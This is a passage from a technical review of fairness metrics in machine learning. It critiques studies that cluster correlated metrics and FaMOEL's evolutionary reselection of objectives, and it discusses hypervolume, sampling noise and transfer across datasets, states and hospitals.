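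Anahideh and colleagues found that the correlations changed both when they kept logistic regression and changed the dataset and when they kept COMPAS and changed the type of model. The number of representatives, counted at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, also varied in both comparisons. Neural networks generally had the weakest correlations and needed the most representatives, and networks with more layers and nodes tended to need even more. The researchers attribute this to flexible models producing a wider range of fairness values, while metrics for models with a straight decision boundary tend to move together.

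Which subset of fairness metrics is representative depends on both the dataset and the type of model. A bank that replaced its logistic regression with a neural network might need a new subset even if its customers stayed the same. *FairFLRep* (2025), which presents a method for repairing unfair neural networks, similarly reports that repairing one fairness metric worsened the others more in VGG16, a large image-recognition network, than in the much simpler LeNet-5.

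The researchers then tested whether improving a cluster's representative metric also improves the others in the cluster. They used exponentiated gradient reduction, a training method that enforces a chosen fairness criterion. On German Credit, enforcing equal opportunity also reduced unfairness in selection rates and in the ratio of false negative rates, which were in the same cluster. Enforcing equalized odds instead worsened predictive parity.

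The finding that the correlations differ between datasets is plausible given the base-rate algebra. But several features of the study could produce such differences even if the underlying relationships were the same.

### Definitions that create differences

Anahideh and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between equal opportunity and the gap in false negative rates on the German Credit dataset. They conclude that reducing unfairness by the first measure will increase it by the second. That cannot happen if both measures are absolute gaps, because the two gaps are then always equal.

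The likely cause is that the listed formulas use the absolute value of the false negative gap but not of the equal opportunity gap. When the unprivileged group has the lower true positive rate, the two metrics have a correlation of −1 even though they improve together. The algorithm then puts them in separate clusters, and a developer may have to balance two metrics that measure the same gap.

The ratio metrics have a related problem. Their ideal value is 1, and the formulas do not convert them into distances from it. Consider two cases in which a second group's selection rate stays at 0.40:

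| Selection rate of the unprivileged group | Ratio of selection rates | Absolute gap | Correlation of ratio and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.20 to 0 | Negative |
| Falls from 0.60 to 0.40 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.20 to 0 | Positive |

Both metrics improve in both cases, but the sign of their correlation depends on which group starts with the higher rate. In Adult, the positive class is a high income and women are the unprivileged group, so the first case is typical. In COMPAS, the positive class is reoffending, and a model that flags Black defendants at a higher rate resembles the second case. The ratio and the gap could therefore share a cluster on COMPAS and fall into different clusters on Adult even if the criteria relate in the same way on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the metrics into objectives.

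Group sizes can also affect the results. The printed formula for the error difference divides each group's errors by the size of the whole population, not by the size of the group. Adult has about twice as many men as women, so a model that was wrong for 20% of men and 20% of women would have an error difference of about 0.07. On a dataset with groups of equal size, the same error rates would give a difference of zero.

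### From a correlation to the effect of an intervention

Anahideh and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for their subsets in their first lemma. If an intervention reduces a representative metric by some amount, any metric whose correlation with it is r falls by r times that amount. At a threshold of 0.5, the other metrics in the cluster would fall by at least half as much as the representative.

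The lemma treats a correlation as a slope. The slope of the best straight line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose that, across the sampled models, the TPR gap has a standard deviation of 0.10, the selection rate gap has a standard deviation of 0.02, and their correlation is 0.9. The slope is then 0.9 × 0.02/0.10 = 0.18. Reducing the TPR gap by 0.10 would go with a fall of about 0.018 in the selection rate gap, but the lemma predicts 0.09. The correlation equals the slope only if both metrics have the same standard deviation, for example after rescaling. This will rarely be true of a mixture of gaps and ratios, as in this study.

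Even the correct slope describes only an average over models made by reweighting cells, and a developer may use a method that changes models in another way. In the German Credit experiment, for example, equalized odds and predictive parity had a correlation of 0.02 for the random forest, which by the lemma means almost no effect, yet enforcing equalized odds made predictive parity worse. Chouldechova's formula gives a reason to expect this, because equal error rates force a gap in PPV when base rates differ.

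Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how much results on a single dataset can depend on how the models were built. Using COMPAS, they added up two kinds of unfairness between groups: miscalibration, and differences in the average scores of people with the same outcome. When they gave the models more features, accuracy rose and the total fell. When they instead penalised the difference in scores among people with a positive outcome, that difference shrank but miscalibration grew, and the total rose as accuracy dropped. A correlation measured across one of these sets of models would therefore not reliably predict the correlation across the other.

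### What an accuracy floor of 0.5 lets through

Step 5 is meant to keep only accurate models, but its accuracy floor of 50% is lower than a model can score by always predicting the most common outcome, such as low income in Adult. That score is about 75% for Adult, 88% for Bank Marketing, 70% for German Credit and, with any rearrest as the outcome, about 54% for COMPAS. The floor is therefore close to this score on COMPAS and far below it on Bank Marketing. The collections of models may differ in quality between datasets, and the correlations could differ for that reason.

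Among models that select people at random, at a rate set for each group, the gaps between groups in selection rate, TPR and FPR are perfectly correlated on any dataset. Suppose a model for Adult gives a positive prediction to 40% of men and 10% of women at random. Its accuracy is about 63%, well above the floor. Because the predictions ignore the outcome, each group's TPR and FPR equal its selection rate, so all three gaps are 0.30. If the model selected 20% of men instead, all three would be 0.10, while the PPV gap would stay at 0.20, the difference in base rates.

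Elzayn and Goldin's identity for yes-or-no classifiers explains how this pattern changes as models improve:

E × D = (weighted PPV and FOR gaps) + (PPV − FOR) × (weighted TPR and FPR gaps)

FOR is the false omission rate. In the brackets before the last multiplication, PPV and FOR are the rates for everyone combined. E is the mean squared error when each person's predicted chance is the overall PPV if the prediction is positive and the overall FOR if it is negative. D, which depends only on the data, is the first group's share of the actual positives minus its share of the actual negatives. Each gap keeps its sign and has more weight when it is measured over many people and both groups are well represented among them.

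In the loan example from the first section, E is 0.219 and D is 0.167, so the left side is 0.0365. The PPV and FOR gaps account for 0.0192 of this, and the TPR and FPR gaps for 0.0173. For an uninformative model, PPV and FOR are equal, so the last term is zero and the error-rate gaps can be any size without affecting the others. For an informative model, if one set of gaps changes, the other set or the accuracy must change to offset it. A sample that mixes both types of model averages over two different relationships. Requiring a minimum balanced accuracy would exclude the random model on every dataset, because that model scores about 0.5.

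### How sampling noise can imitate dependence on the data

German Credit has only 1,000 records. A 30% test set contains about 56 borrowers aged 25 or under, of whom about 24 are bad credit risks. Changing the prediction for one of those 24 moves the group's false positive rate by about 4 percentage points, so some of the variation between models is due to chance.

Chance variation weakens the correlation between metrics that depend on different people, such as the TPR and FPR gaps. If two metrics have a true correlation of 0.8, but half of the variance in each is due to chance, the expected correlation is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the metrics would be in the same cluster on a large dataset but in different clusters on a small one. Chance variation can also strengthen the correlation between metrics calculated from the same people. Equalized odds includes the TPR gap, so chance error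 from a small number of positives pushes both metrics in the same direction.

Anahideh and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in their correlations. They take each correlation's standard deviation over the 30 rounds, divide it by √30 and multiply by the usual factor for the confidence level. They plot the result for one pair, the FPR ratio and equal opportunity, and report that other pairs behave similarly. The error bars are small and shrink as the number of rounds grows from 2 to 30. The differences are therefore unlikely to come from training too few models or from one odd split.

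But every round draws on the same 1,000 borrowers' records, so more rounds would shrink the error bars towards zero without adding any borrowers. The bars therefore indicate how much the average would change if someone reran the procedure on those records, not how much it would change with another 1,000 borrowers from the same bank.

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, address a similar problem in cross-validation, where a researcher divides one dataset into parts and tests on each in turn. They repeated tenfold cross-validation with 100 different divisions of German Credit and found that equal opportunity varied more than accuracy. Because the training sets overlap, the results are correlated, and the variance of an average of K results is:

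ψ × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K

Here ψ is the variance of a single result and ρ is the correlation between results. If ρ were 0.3 over 30 rounds (an invented value), the true standard error would be about three times the one calculated as if the rounds were independent. More rounds could not reduce the variance of the mean below 0.3ψ.

Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, describe a procedure that comes closer to what is needed. They resample the entire dataset with replacement before splitting it, which imitates collecting new people. They then resample the training part again to fit each model, which captures the variation from fitting. Applying this procedure here would mean running all 30 rounds on each resampled dataset and measuring how much the correlations vary. It would be sensible to keep copies of the same record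 together when splitting, because a person drawn twice could otherwise land in both the training and the validation part.

A researcher could test whether size explains the difference between Adult and German Credit by drawing many samples of 1,000 people from Adult and repeating the analysis on each. Noise would be a good explanation if the correlations on these samples resembled those on German Credit, but not if they stayed close to the full Adult results.

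### The same dataset, prepared differently

Some apparent dependence on the dataset may come from how researchers prepare the data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) examined nine articles that used the Bank Marketing dataset and found seven different combinations of file version, protected attribute and grouping. It trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them by equalized odds gap. Rankings from different combinations had an average Spearman correlation of 0.04, compared with 0.75 for rankings by F1 score, a measure of predictive performance. One model was the second fairest under one combination and the second least fair under another.

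The experiment compares one metric across versions of a dataset and does not compare two metrics within a version. But if data preparation changes how models rank on equalized odds, it can also change how equalized odds correlates with other metrics. Some of the changes in ranking may be noise, since the gap between the fairest and least fair model averaged only 0.10.

### A cleaner comparison of three datasets

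*FairGridSearch* avoids several of these problems. It uses absolute gaps and applies the same 930 configurations to Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The configurations combine six model types with different settings, nine methods for reducing bias and five thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. Each result is an average over ten test sets.

The correlations still varied substantially. The gaps in selection rate, TPR and average odds were more closely related to each other on COMPAS and German Credit than on Adult. Of the FOR gap's negative correlations, the one with the selection rate gap on Adult was especially strong.

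Base rates and thresholds probably explain part of that last result. A model for Adult that selects nobody has no selection gap, but its FOR in each group equals the base rate, so the FOR gap between men and women is 0.20. A model with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups has a selection gap of 0.12 and an FOR gap of 0.07. Lowering the threshold from a very strict level can therefore widen one gap and narrow the other. On German Credit, where 70% of borrowers are good risks, the same thresholds select a much larger share of people, and the relationship need not be the same. (*FairGridSearch* compares racial groups on Adult, so its exact figures will differ.)

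This is better evidence that observed correlations depend on the data, although it covers only three datasets. The models for each dataset are tested on the same people, so the usual significance tests, which assume independent observations, overstate the certainty of the correlations. The German Credit results are weaker still because they compare men and women using records that do not reliably identify sex.

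## Training experiments in which the objectives change

Zhang and colleagues' training method, fairness-aware multiobjective evolutionary learning (FaMOEL), reselects its objectives during training. The results are their main experimental evidence against using one subset for all data.

### How a population of networks evolves

Ordinary training improves a single neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Fairness gaps are hard to reduce this way because they depend on counts of yes-or-no predictions. A tiny change in the weights usually changes nobody's prediction, so the gap stays the same until one person's score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (Liu and Vicente, 2020) avoids this problem by replacing the selection gap with a smooth substitute,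 based on the covariance between a person's group and the model's score. Evolutionary methods can use the gaps themselves because they only need to compare models.

FaMOEL keeps a population of networks with the same structure, each with one hidden layer of 8 to 64 units, and treats the weights of each network as a list of numbers. Every round, or generation, has five steps:

1. **Parent selection.** Choose promising networks from the population.
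2. **Crossover.** Blend the weights of two parents. For each weight, draw a random number u between 0 and 1. One child receives u times the first parent's weight plus (1 − u) times the second's, and the other child receives the reverse. If the parents' weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and u is 0.25, the children's weights are 0.65 and 0.35.
3. **Mutation.** Add a small random number to every weight.
4. **Partial training.** Improve each child briefly by gradient descent.
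5. **Survival selection.** Measure the children on validation data, then keep the best networks from the old population and the children combined.

"Best" has no single meaning when there are several objectives, so selection relies on dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the population's Pareto front. FaMOEL keeps two collections of 100 networks, one chosen for closeness to the best achievable front and the other for variety. After 100 generations, the developer can choose from a set of models with different trade-offs.

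### Hypervolume

Comparing two such methods means comparing the sets of models they produce. The usual overall score for a set is hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates, bounded by a reference point with poor values on every objective. Zhang and colleagues rescale the objectives and place the reference point at 1.2 on each.

Suppose model A has an error of 0.2 and a fairness gap of 0.8, model B has 0.6 and 0.3, and lower is better for both. With a reference point of 1.2 on each objective, A dominates a rectangle of 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 and B dominates one of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The rectangles overlap by 0.24, so the hypervolume of the set, which is the total area they cover, is 0.70. Adding a third model at 0.4 and 0.5 raises the hypervolume to 0.76 because the new model fills part of the corner between A and B. A set can therefore score higher by containing better models or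 by covering more of the possible trade-offs.

With 26 objectives, the rectangles become 26-dimensional boxes, and the highest possible score is 1.2²⁶, or about 114. The volume of one model's box is the product of 26 lengths, one for each objective, so near-duplicate objectives count more than once. For example, the 26 include both the true positive and the false negative rate gap, as well as nine inequality indices. Hypervolume gives some ideas of fairness more weight than others merely because the list contains more versions of them.

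### Why 26 objectives are too many

Dominance stops being useful as the number of objectives grows, because almost no model dominates another and dominance can hardly be used to separate good models from bad ones. If the objectives were independent, the chance that one of two random models dominates the other would be 2/2ᵐ for m objectives. That is 50% for two objectives, 1.6% for seven, and about one in 34 million for 26. Real objectives are correlated, so the true chances are higher, but they still fall as objectives are added.

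The results fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues trained on all 26 objectives, the final models were more widely spread than FaMOEL's on all 12 datasets but further from the best known front on 11 of them.

Optimising a handful of objectives together seems manageable. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, used evolutionary search to choose the settings of random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on five datasets. They optimised predictive performance and four fairness metrics together in some runs, and performance and one fairness metric at a time in others. The hypervolumes from the two approaches had a correlation of 0.991. The correlation could be this high even if one approach were always slightly worse, but Robertson and colleagues report that the two reached similar trade-offs.

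### The first fixed set

FaMOEL grew out of work with fixed objectives. *Fairer Machine Learning Through Multi-objective Evolutionary Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic approach of evolving models on accuracy and several fairness measures at once. In *Mitigating Unfairness via Evolutionary Multi-objective Ensemble Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained models on accuracy and eight fairness metrics, which they chose to represent a list of 16 based on Anahideh and colleagues' correlations. Gradient descent reduced only the prediction error, because none of the eight metrics could serve directly as a loss function, so any pressure towards fairness came from selection.

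They tested this fixed set on 15 datasets, 11 of which had not been used to choose it. Over 100 generations, the hypervolume for accuracy and the eight metrics not used in training rose on 12 of the 15. The only exceptions were three datasets on which the hypervolume for the training objectives did not improve either, possibly because of overfitting on at least one of them.

This is weaker evidence for a fixed set than it appears, because most of the unused metrics were close relatives of the ones used in training:

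| Unused metric | Closest training objective |
|---|---|
| Equal opportunity gap | Identical to the false negative rate gap |
| Equalized odds gap | Average of the false positive and false negative rate gaps |
| Error rate ratio | Error rate gap |
| False positive rate ratio | False positive rate gap |
| False discovery rate gap, PPV gap | False discovery rate ratio |
| Selection rate gap and ratio | None that compares the same rate |

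Only the last two test whether the set represents a different kind of fairness. Both hypervolumes also included accuracy, so better accuracy alone could raise them.

On four datasets, the hypervolume rose for the eight training metrics and for the eight unused ones, but fell when all 16 were measured together. The researchers left the explanation to future work. This can happen, for example, when a model that scores 0.4 on each of two objectives is replaced by two models, one scoring 0.1 and 1.1 and the other 1.1 and 0.1. The best value on each objective improves from 0.4 to 0.1, but with a reference point of 1.2 the joint hypervolume drops from 0.64 to 0.21. An organisation usually deploys a single model, so it gains little from a population in which different models are fair by different metrics.

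### How FaMOEL chooses its objectives

FaMOEL adds a selection of objectives to every generation:

1. While the generation number is below ten, use all 26 objectives, so that the search starts broadly.
2. In each generation, calculate how every pair of objectives is related across the current population. The measure, a modified form of nonlinear correlation information entropy, runs from −1 to 1 like an ordinary correlation but also detects curved relationships.
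3. From the tenth generation, average the last ten of these correlation tables.
4. For each objective still available, add up its negative correlations. Select the objective with the lowest total, which is the one in most conflict with the rest. (If the table has no negative correlations, select the objective with the highest total.)
5. Remove every remaining objective whose correlation with the selected one is above 0.22.
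6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no objectives are left, then use the selected ones to choose parents and survivors.

The invented dataset B from the previous section illustrates steps 4 to 6. The TPR gap has correlations of −0.3 with the selection gap and −0.2 with the PPV gap, for a total of −0.5, so the algorithm selects it first. It then removes the FPR gap, whose correlation with the TPR gap is 0.7. Of the two gaps that remain, the selection gap has the lower total, so the algorithm selects it and removes the PPV gap, whose correlation with the selection gap is 0.6. The algorithm would train on the TPR and selection gaps until the correlations changed.

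A threshold of 0.22 is low, so an objective can drop out even if it has no close substitute. An ordinary correlation of that size accounts for less than 5% of the variation, although the entropy-based measure is not directly comparable. A dropped objective can return in a later generation if its correlations change.

### Results on twelve datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared FaMOEL with training on all 26 objectives and with training on a fixed set of seven: accuracy and one fairness metric from each of six clusters in *Fair Enough*. The six metrics were the false omission rate gap, the false positive rate ratio, the false discovery rate ratio, two entropy indices, and differential fairness bias amplification. They ran each method 50 times per dataset, ten times on each of five splits of the data, and all three methods took about the same computing time. The table gives the mean hypervolume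 on test data, and the verdicts are based on the researchers' significance tests.

| Dataset | Source of the fixed set? | Over 20,000 records? | All 26 | Fixed set | FaMOEL | Fixed set or FaMOEL better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart health | Yes | No | 14.7 | 17.4 | 15.1 | Fixed set |
| Titanic | Yes | No | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 | Fixed set |
| German Credit | Yes | No | 43.6 | 45.4 | 44.2 | Tie |
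| Student performance | Yes | No | 36.8 | 41.9 | 42.0 | Tie |
| COMPAS | Yes | No | 20.7 | 22.2 | 21.4 | Tie |
| Bank Marketing | Yes | Yes | 17.4 | 19.0 | 20.5 | FaMOEL |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | 4.58 | 4.99 | 5.48 | FaMOEL |
| Drug consumption | No | No | 12.3 | 12.2 | 12.9 | FaMOEL |
| Patient treatment | No | No | 42.3 | 45.9 | 47.3 | Tie |
| Law School | No | Yes | 67.0 | 72.9 | 75.6 | FaMOEL |
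| Taiwanese credit | No | Yes | 21.2 | 24.6 | 25.7 | FaMOEL |
| Dutch census | No | Yes | 3.75 | 4.17 | 4.37 | FaMOEL |

The fixed set beat FaMOEL on two of the 12 datasets, tied on four and lost on six. On those six, FaMOEL's mean hypervolume was 4% to 10% higher. Training on all 26 objectives tied with FaMOEL on three datasets and lost on the other nine. The fixed set had a higher mean hypervolume than all 26 objectives on 11 datasets, including four of the five not used to select it.

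The methods rank differently on convergence, which Zhang and colleagues measured as the average distance between each method's models and the best front that any of the methods had found. The fixed set converged better than FaMOEL on seven datasets and tied on five. (The totals row in the article gives four ties, but the table's entries show five.) FaMOEL's models were more widely spread on five datasets and less widely spread on one. The fixed set tended to produce models that were closer to the front but covered less of it. FaMOEL might therefore suit a developer who wants many trade-offs to choose from, though the fixed set might do better if the developer's preferred trade-off lies in the part it covers.

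The comparison between old and new datasets is only weak evidence that a fixed set fails to transfer, because there are so few datasets. FaMOEL was better on two of the seven datasets from which the set came and on four of the five new ones, as one would expect if the set suited only its original data. But if FaMOEL's six wins had been spread at random over the 12 datasets, at least four would have been on the new ones about 12% of the time.

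The results divide more clearly by dataset size. FaMOEL won on all five datasets with more than 20,000 records, two of them old and three new, but on only one of the seven smaller datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small samples may partly explain its weaker results. Unlike the fixed set, FaMOEL has to estimate the correlations from a validation set containing a fifth of the records, and those estimates are noisy when the dataset is small.

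Zhang and colleagues used some of the new datasets to choose FaMOEL's threshold. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 on all 12 datasets, then settled on 0.22 after a finer search on Patient treatment and Law School, two of the five new ones. They acknowledge that the best threshold depends on the dataset, so even the adaptive method has a fixed setting that may not transfer.

### Is it the data or the stage of training?

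FaMOEL can beat a general fixed set by adapting to the dataset and by adapting to the stage of training. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues recorded which objectives FaMOEL selected in more than 60 of 100 generations on each dataset (the article has "among 10 generations", which must mean 100). They then trained with those objectives from start to finish. FaMOEL beat these tailored sets on seven datasets, tied on four and lost on one, the Dutch census. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the objectives should change during training.

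The article does not compare the general fixed set with the tailored lists, but FaMOEL's figures are identical in both experiments, so the scores appear to be on the same scale and can be compared. The general set had the higher mean hypervolume on eight of the 12 datasets. The tailored lists had the higher mean on the four largest datasets (Bank Marketing, Adult, Taiwanese credit and the Dutch census). The differences have not been tested for significance, and on COMPAS the means were almost equal (22.2 and 22.1). Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that a dataset needs its own list unless the dataset is large.

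The objectives that FaMOEL selects often for a dataset are not necessarily the best fixed list for it. FaMOEL may select an objective often because it conflicts with the others, and two objectives that alternate during training may each be selected too rarely to make the list. The lists for German Credit and Law School even omit accuracy.

FaMOEL's advantage may also come from its broad start rather than from tracking the correlations, since it begins with all 26 objectives, whereas the fixed sets apply from the first generation. One control would give the fixed sets the same broad start, and another would change the objectives at random. The details of the selection rule matter too. Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing rule by adding the broad start, the ten-generation average and the constant threshold. With the original rule, which also reselects objectives in every generation, hypervolume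 was lower than FaMOEL's on five datasets and higher on two. Mean hypervolume with the original rule was below the general fixed set's on seven of the 12 datasets, so changing the objectives during training does not guarantee a better result than a fixed set.

### What the selected objectives have in common

No two datasets have the same list of frequently selected objectives. The lists range from five objectives, for Heart health and Titanic, to 11 for Taiwanese credit. Zhang and colleagues treat such differences as evidence that the right subset depends on the data.

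But many of the differences are between two forms of the same comparison. For example, Adult's list has the false discovery rate gap, while COMPAS's has the false discovery rate ratio. The next table shows how many lists contain each comparison in either form.

| What the objective measures | Lists that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Differential fairness bias amplification | 12 |
| False omission rates | 11 |
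| False discovery rates (equivalent to PPV) | 10 |
| True positive or false negative rates | 10 |
| Accuracy | 10 |
| Error rates | 8 |
| False positive rates | 6 |
| Between-group inequality | 5 |
| Selection rates | 4 |

Nine lists contain all of the first four kinds. The exceptions are Heart health, Titanic and Student performance, which are all small. This overlap suggests that the four kinds could form the core of a fixed set.

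Differential fairness bias amplification, the one metric on every list, measures how much more unequal a model's predictions are than the recorded outcomes. For two groups, differential fairness is the largest logarithm of the ratio between the groups' rates, taken over positive and negative outcomes. In the loan example, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.30, which gives log 2 = 0.69. Among the recorded outcomes, the largest ratio is between the shares of defaulters, 0.50 and 0.33, which gives log 1.5 = 0.41. The amplification is the difference, 0.29 before rounding. (Practical versions smooth the rates slightly.)

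The second part depends only on the data, so it is the same for every model tested on the same people. Minimising the metric therefore means making the groups' rates of positive and negative predictions more equal, which is a form of statistical parity. The selection rate gap and ratio may appear on so few lists because this closely related objective is already there. In effect, FaMOEL selected some version of statistical parity as an objective on every dataset.

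The lists also suggest that the fixed set was not strong. Its two entropy indices appear on none of the 12 lists, and it lacks the false negative rate ratio, which appears on ten. Zhang and colleagues compared FaMOEL with only one fixed set, which was built from clusters of signed metrics, although the training objectives are unsigned. A set built from the common core might do better. A fair test would require choosing that set on some of the datasets and evaluating it on the rest.

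Robertson and colleagues provide more direct evidence that these relationships depend on the data. They optimised performance together with one fairness metric at a time, then measured how much worse the results were on each other metric than when that metric was optimised directly. This tests whether one metric can stand in for others, as a representative metric is supposed to. The conflicts between metrics depended strongly on the dataset and slightly on the type of model. For random forests on Law School, the three group metrics (statistical parity, equal opportunity and average odds) did not conflict with one another, but all of them conflicted with a simple metric of individual fairness. Bank Marketing and Adult showed similar conflicts, perhaps because both outcomes reflect people's finances. If related tasks share a pattern, a fixed set of metrics might work for a class of tasks even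 if it does not work for all data.

### Correlations that change during training

The best argument for reselecting objectives during training comes from the Drug consumption data, where the task is to predict whether a person has ever used hallucinogenic mushrooms. In one trial, the false omission rate gap was positively correlated with nine inequality indices at generation 1 and negatively correlated with them at generation 50. A developer who chose a subset of objectives at the start might use the indices as a proxy for the gap, and later training would then improve the indices while widening the gap.

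These correlations describe the population of networks at one moment, so selection can change them even if the data stay the same. At generation 1, the networks have had only brief training, and a poor network may do badly on both measures. Selection removes such networks, and among the survivors, those that are better on one measure are more likely to be worse on the other. With only two objectives, this must happen, because if no model dominates another, a lower value on one always comes with a higher value on the other. The reversal is still a practical problem for a fixed subset, but it is weak evidence about how the two metrics relate in the population of drug users. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a single trial, so it is unclear how common such reversals are.

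Studies of larger models have tracked fairness during training without changing the objectives. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025) followed the language model Pythia-6.9b on a gender prediction task. During training, the model came to predict "male" better and more confidently than "female", and stopping early would have made it 92.5% fairer by the study's own metric. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) added a fixed fairness penalty to the training of a model that classifies data in tables. Two fairness metrics, one of them statistical parity, were better than in a matching model trained without the penalty, from early in training until the end. These results are averages over ten tasks, so they could hide a task where the two metrics diverged, but they show that a fixed objective can improve more than one metric throughout training.

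### Later evolutionary methods and larger models

Later work has mostly kept the objectives fixed. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, evolved the weights that a random forest gives to training examples, with one weight for each combination of group and outcome. They compared evolved weights with equal weights and with weights from a standard formula, using hypervolume on 11 datasets. The number of datasets on which evolved weights beat both alternatives depended on the pair of objectives:

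| Performance objective | Statistical parity | Equality of false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 2 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 7 | 5 |

The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives. Saini and colleagues suggest that statistical parity is sometimes easier to improve because a model can make fewer positive predictions in every group, which narrows the gap between groups without helping anyone. A count of wins by hypervolume can therefore change greatly with the choice of objectives, even on the same datasets. FaMOEL's six wins out of 12 likewise apply to its own list of 26 objectives.

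Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to BERT, a language model much larger than the networks in FaMOEL. They evolved 50 copies for 20 generations, merging two models' weights for crossover and adding random noise for mutation. The task was to tell teachers from surgeons in short biographies, and the two objectives were error and the gap in true positive rates between women and men. Across ten runs, some of the evolved models dominated the results of six other training methods. The researchers take a correlation of −0.81 among the models on the Pareto front as evidence of a strong conflict between accuracy and fairness. But any front with two objectives has a negative correlation, so this figure does not establish how strongly the two objectives conflict in general.

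Dhar, Das and Deb (2026), in *Multi-Objective Orchestration of Small Language Model Ensembles*, used five language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their search evolved the priorities that determine how much each model contributes to a combined answer, without changing the models. The three objectives were accuracy, diversity and fairness. They measured fairness by the toxicity of the models' responses to 33 unfinished statements about occupations, ethnic groups, religions and other identities. They acknowledge that toxicity is only a proxy and does not show whether a system works less well for some groups.

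Neither of these language-model studies reselects its objectives during the search or compares a large set of fairness metrics. The evidence that reselecting objectives helps still comes from experiments on networks with one hidden layer and at most 64 units.

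## Whether fairness results carry over to new places, years and tasks

Adult, COMPAS and German Credit differ in country, decade, outcome and features. Most organisations that deploy a model face a smaller change. A hospital may adopt a model that another hospital trained, or a lender may keep using last year's model. Studies of related populations come closer to these situations, but they deal with three different failures:

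- **Model failure.** A model satisfies a criterion in one population and violates the same criterion in another.
- **Compatibility failure.** A developer can satisfy two criteria together in one population but not in another.
- **Representation failure.** One metric is a good guide to others in one population but not in another.

Suppose a lender's model satisfies statistical parity in one city but has a selection gap of 0.15 in the next. This model failure isn't evidence against statistical parity as a criterion, because the lender can retrain the model or move its thresholds, and it noticed the gap only by applying the same criterion in both cities. The other two failures count directly against a fixed set. If compatibility fails, a list of criteria that a model could meet in the first city may be impossible to meet in the second. If representation fails, a short list chosen in the first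 city may miss a kind of unfairness in the second.

### Census data across states and years

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) builds a replacement for the Adult dataset from a survey that the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Its five prediction tasks are income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time. Each task has a separate dataset for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 per task, all with the same features and outcome.

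For the income task, a model trained on one state and tested on all 50 had a selection gap between racial groups that varied substantially from one test state to another. Even after the model's thresholds were adjusted to achieve statistical parity in the training state, it could still violate parity in other states. Equal opportunity was just as unpredictable across states.

Results were much more stable over time. A model trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, but its selection gap and true positive rate gap stayed almost constant. The same was true of models adjusted for fairness. But over a longer period, from the 1994 survey behind Adult to the 2018 data, the gap in true positive rates between white and Black people grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. These two figures are not directly comparable, because both tasks use a cutoff of $50,000, which about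 24% of people exceeded in the first dataset and 37% in the second.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) found more consistent results across states. It trained several methods on California's public health insurance data and tested them on eight states. The paper's own method had the best score for equality of error rates in every state, while three standard fairness methods stayed close to an ordinary classifier. But the groups in this dataset have very similar base rates, which makes it an easy case.

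Ding and colleagues' clearest evidence that fairness criteria can be incompatible comes from an experiment on a single population. They reconstructed the Adult dataset from the original census files, which record exact incomes, and moved the cutoff for a "high" income from $6,000 to about $70,000. This changed the outcome being predicted but not the people or their features. When they used a standard training method to enforce statistical parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cutoff rose. Enforcing either criterion also reduced accuracy significantly more at cutoffs near $25,000 than near $50,000.

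The base-rate equation suggests why the conflict grows, since the ratio between the groups' base rates grows with the cutoff. At $50,000, about 24% of the whole population is positive but only 12% of Black people are, whereas at a very low cutoff nearly everyone in every group is positive. (At high cutoffs there are few positives, so the estimates of equal opportunity are also less certain.)

The comparisons between states do not test whether a subset of metrics can represent the rest, because Ding and colleagues report each criterion separately. A direct test would choose a subset on some states, then check on the others whether improving those metrics also improves the ones left out. The 255 matching datasets would suit such a test well. The nearest tests so far are Miron and colleagues' comparison of correlation patterns and the trial of a fixed set on five new benchmarks, which relied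 mostly on unrelated datasets.

### The same patients, different outcomes

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) tested compatibility on a larger scale, across 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient grouping. The data came from three medical databases: 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, about 8 million from the US insurance database Optum, and 26,170 from intensive care units in Boston. The outcomes included death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. The study grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

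For each combination, they trained neural networks with a penalty for violating statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. They increased the penalty in ten steps and measured its effect on the other criteria. Their metrics compare the groups' whole distributions of predicted risk, so the results do not depend on a threshold. The table shows the cases they describe in most detail.

| Database | Outcome and groups | Criterion penalised | Effect on the other criterion |
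|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Death, by age, sex or race | Equal opportunity | Statistical parity got worse |
| Stanford | Readmission, by age | Equal opportunity | Statistical parity improved |
| Stanford | Death, by race | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity improved |
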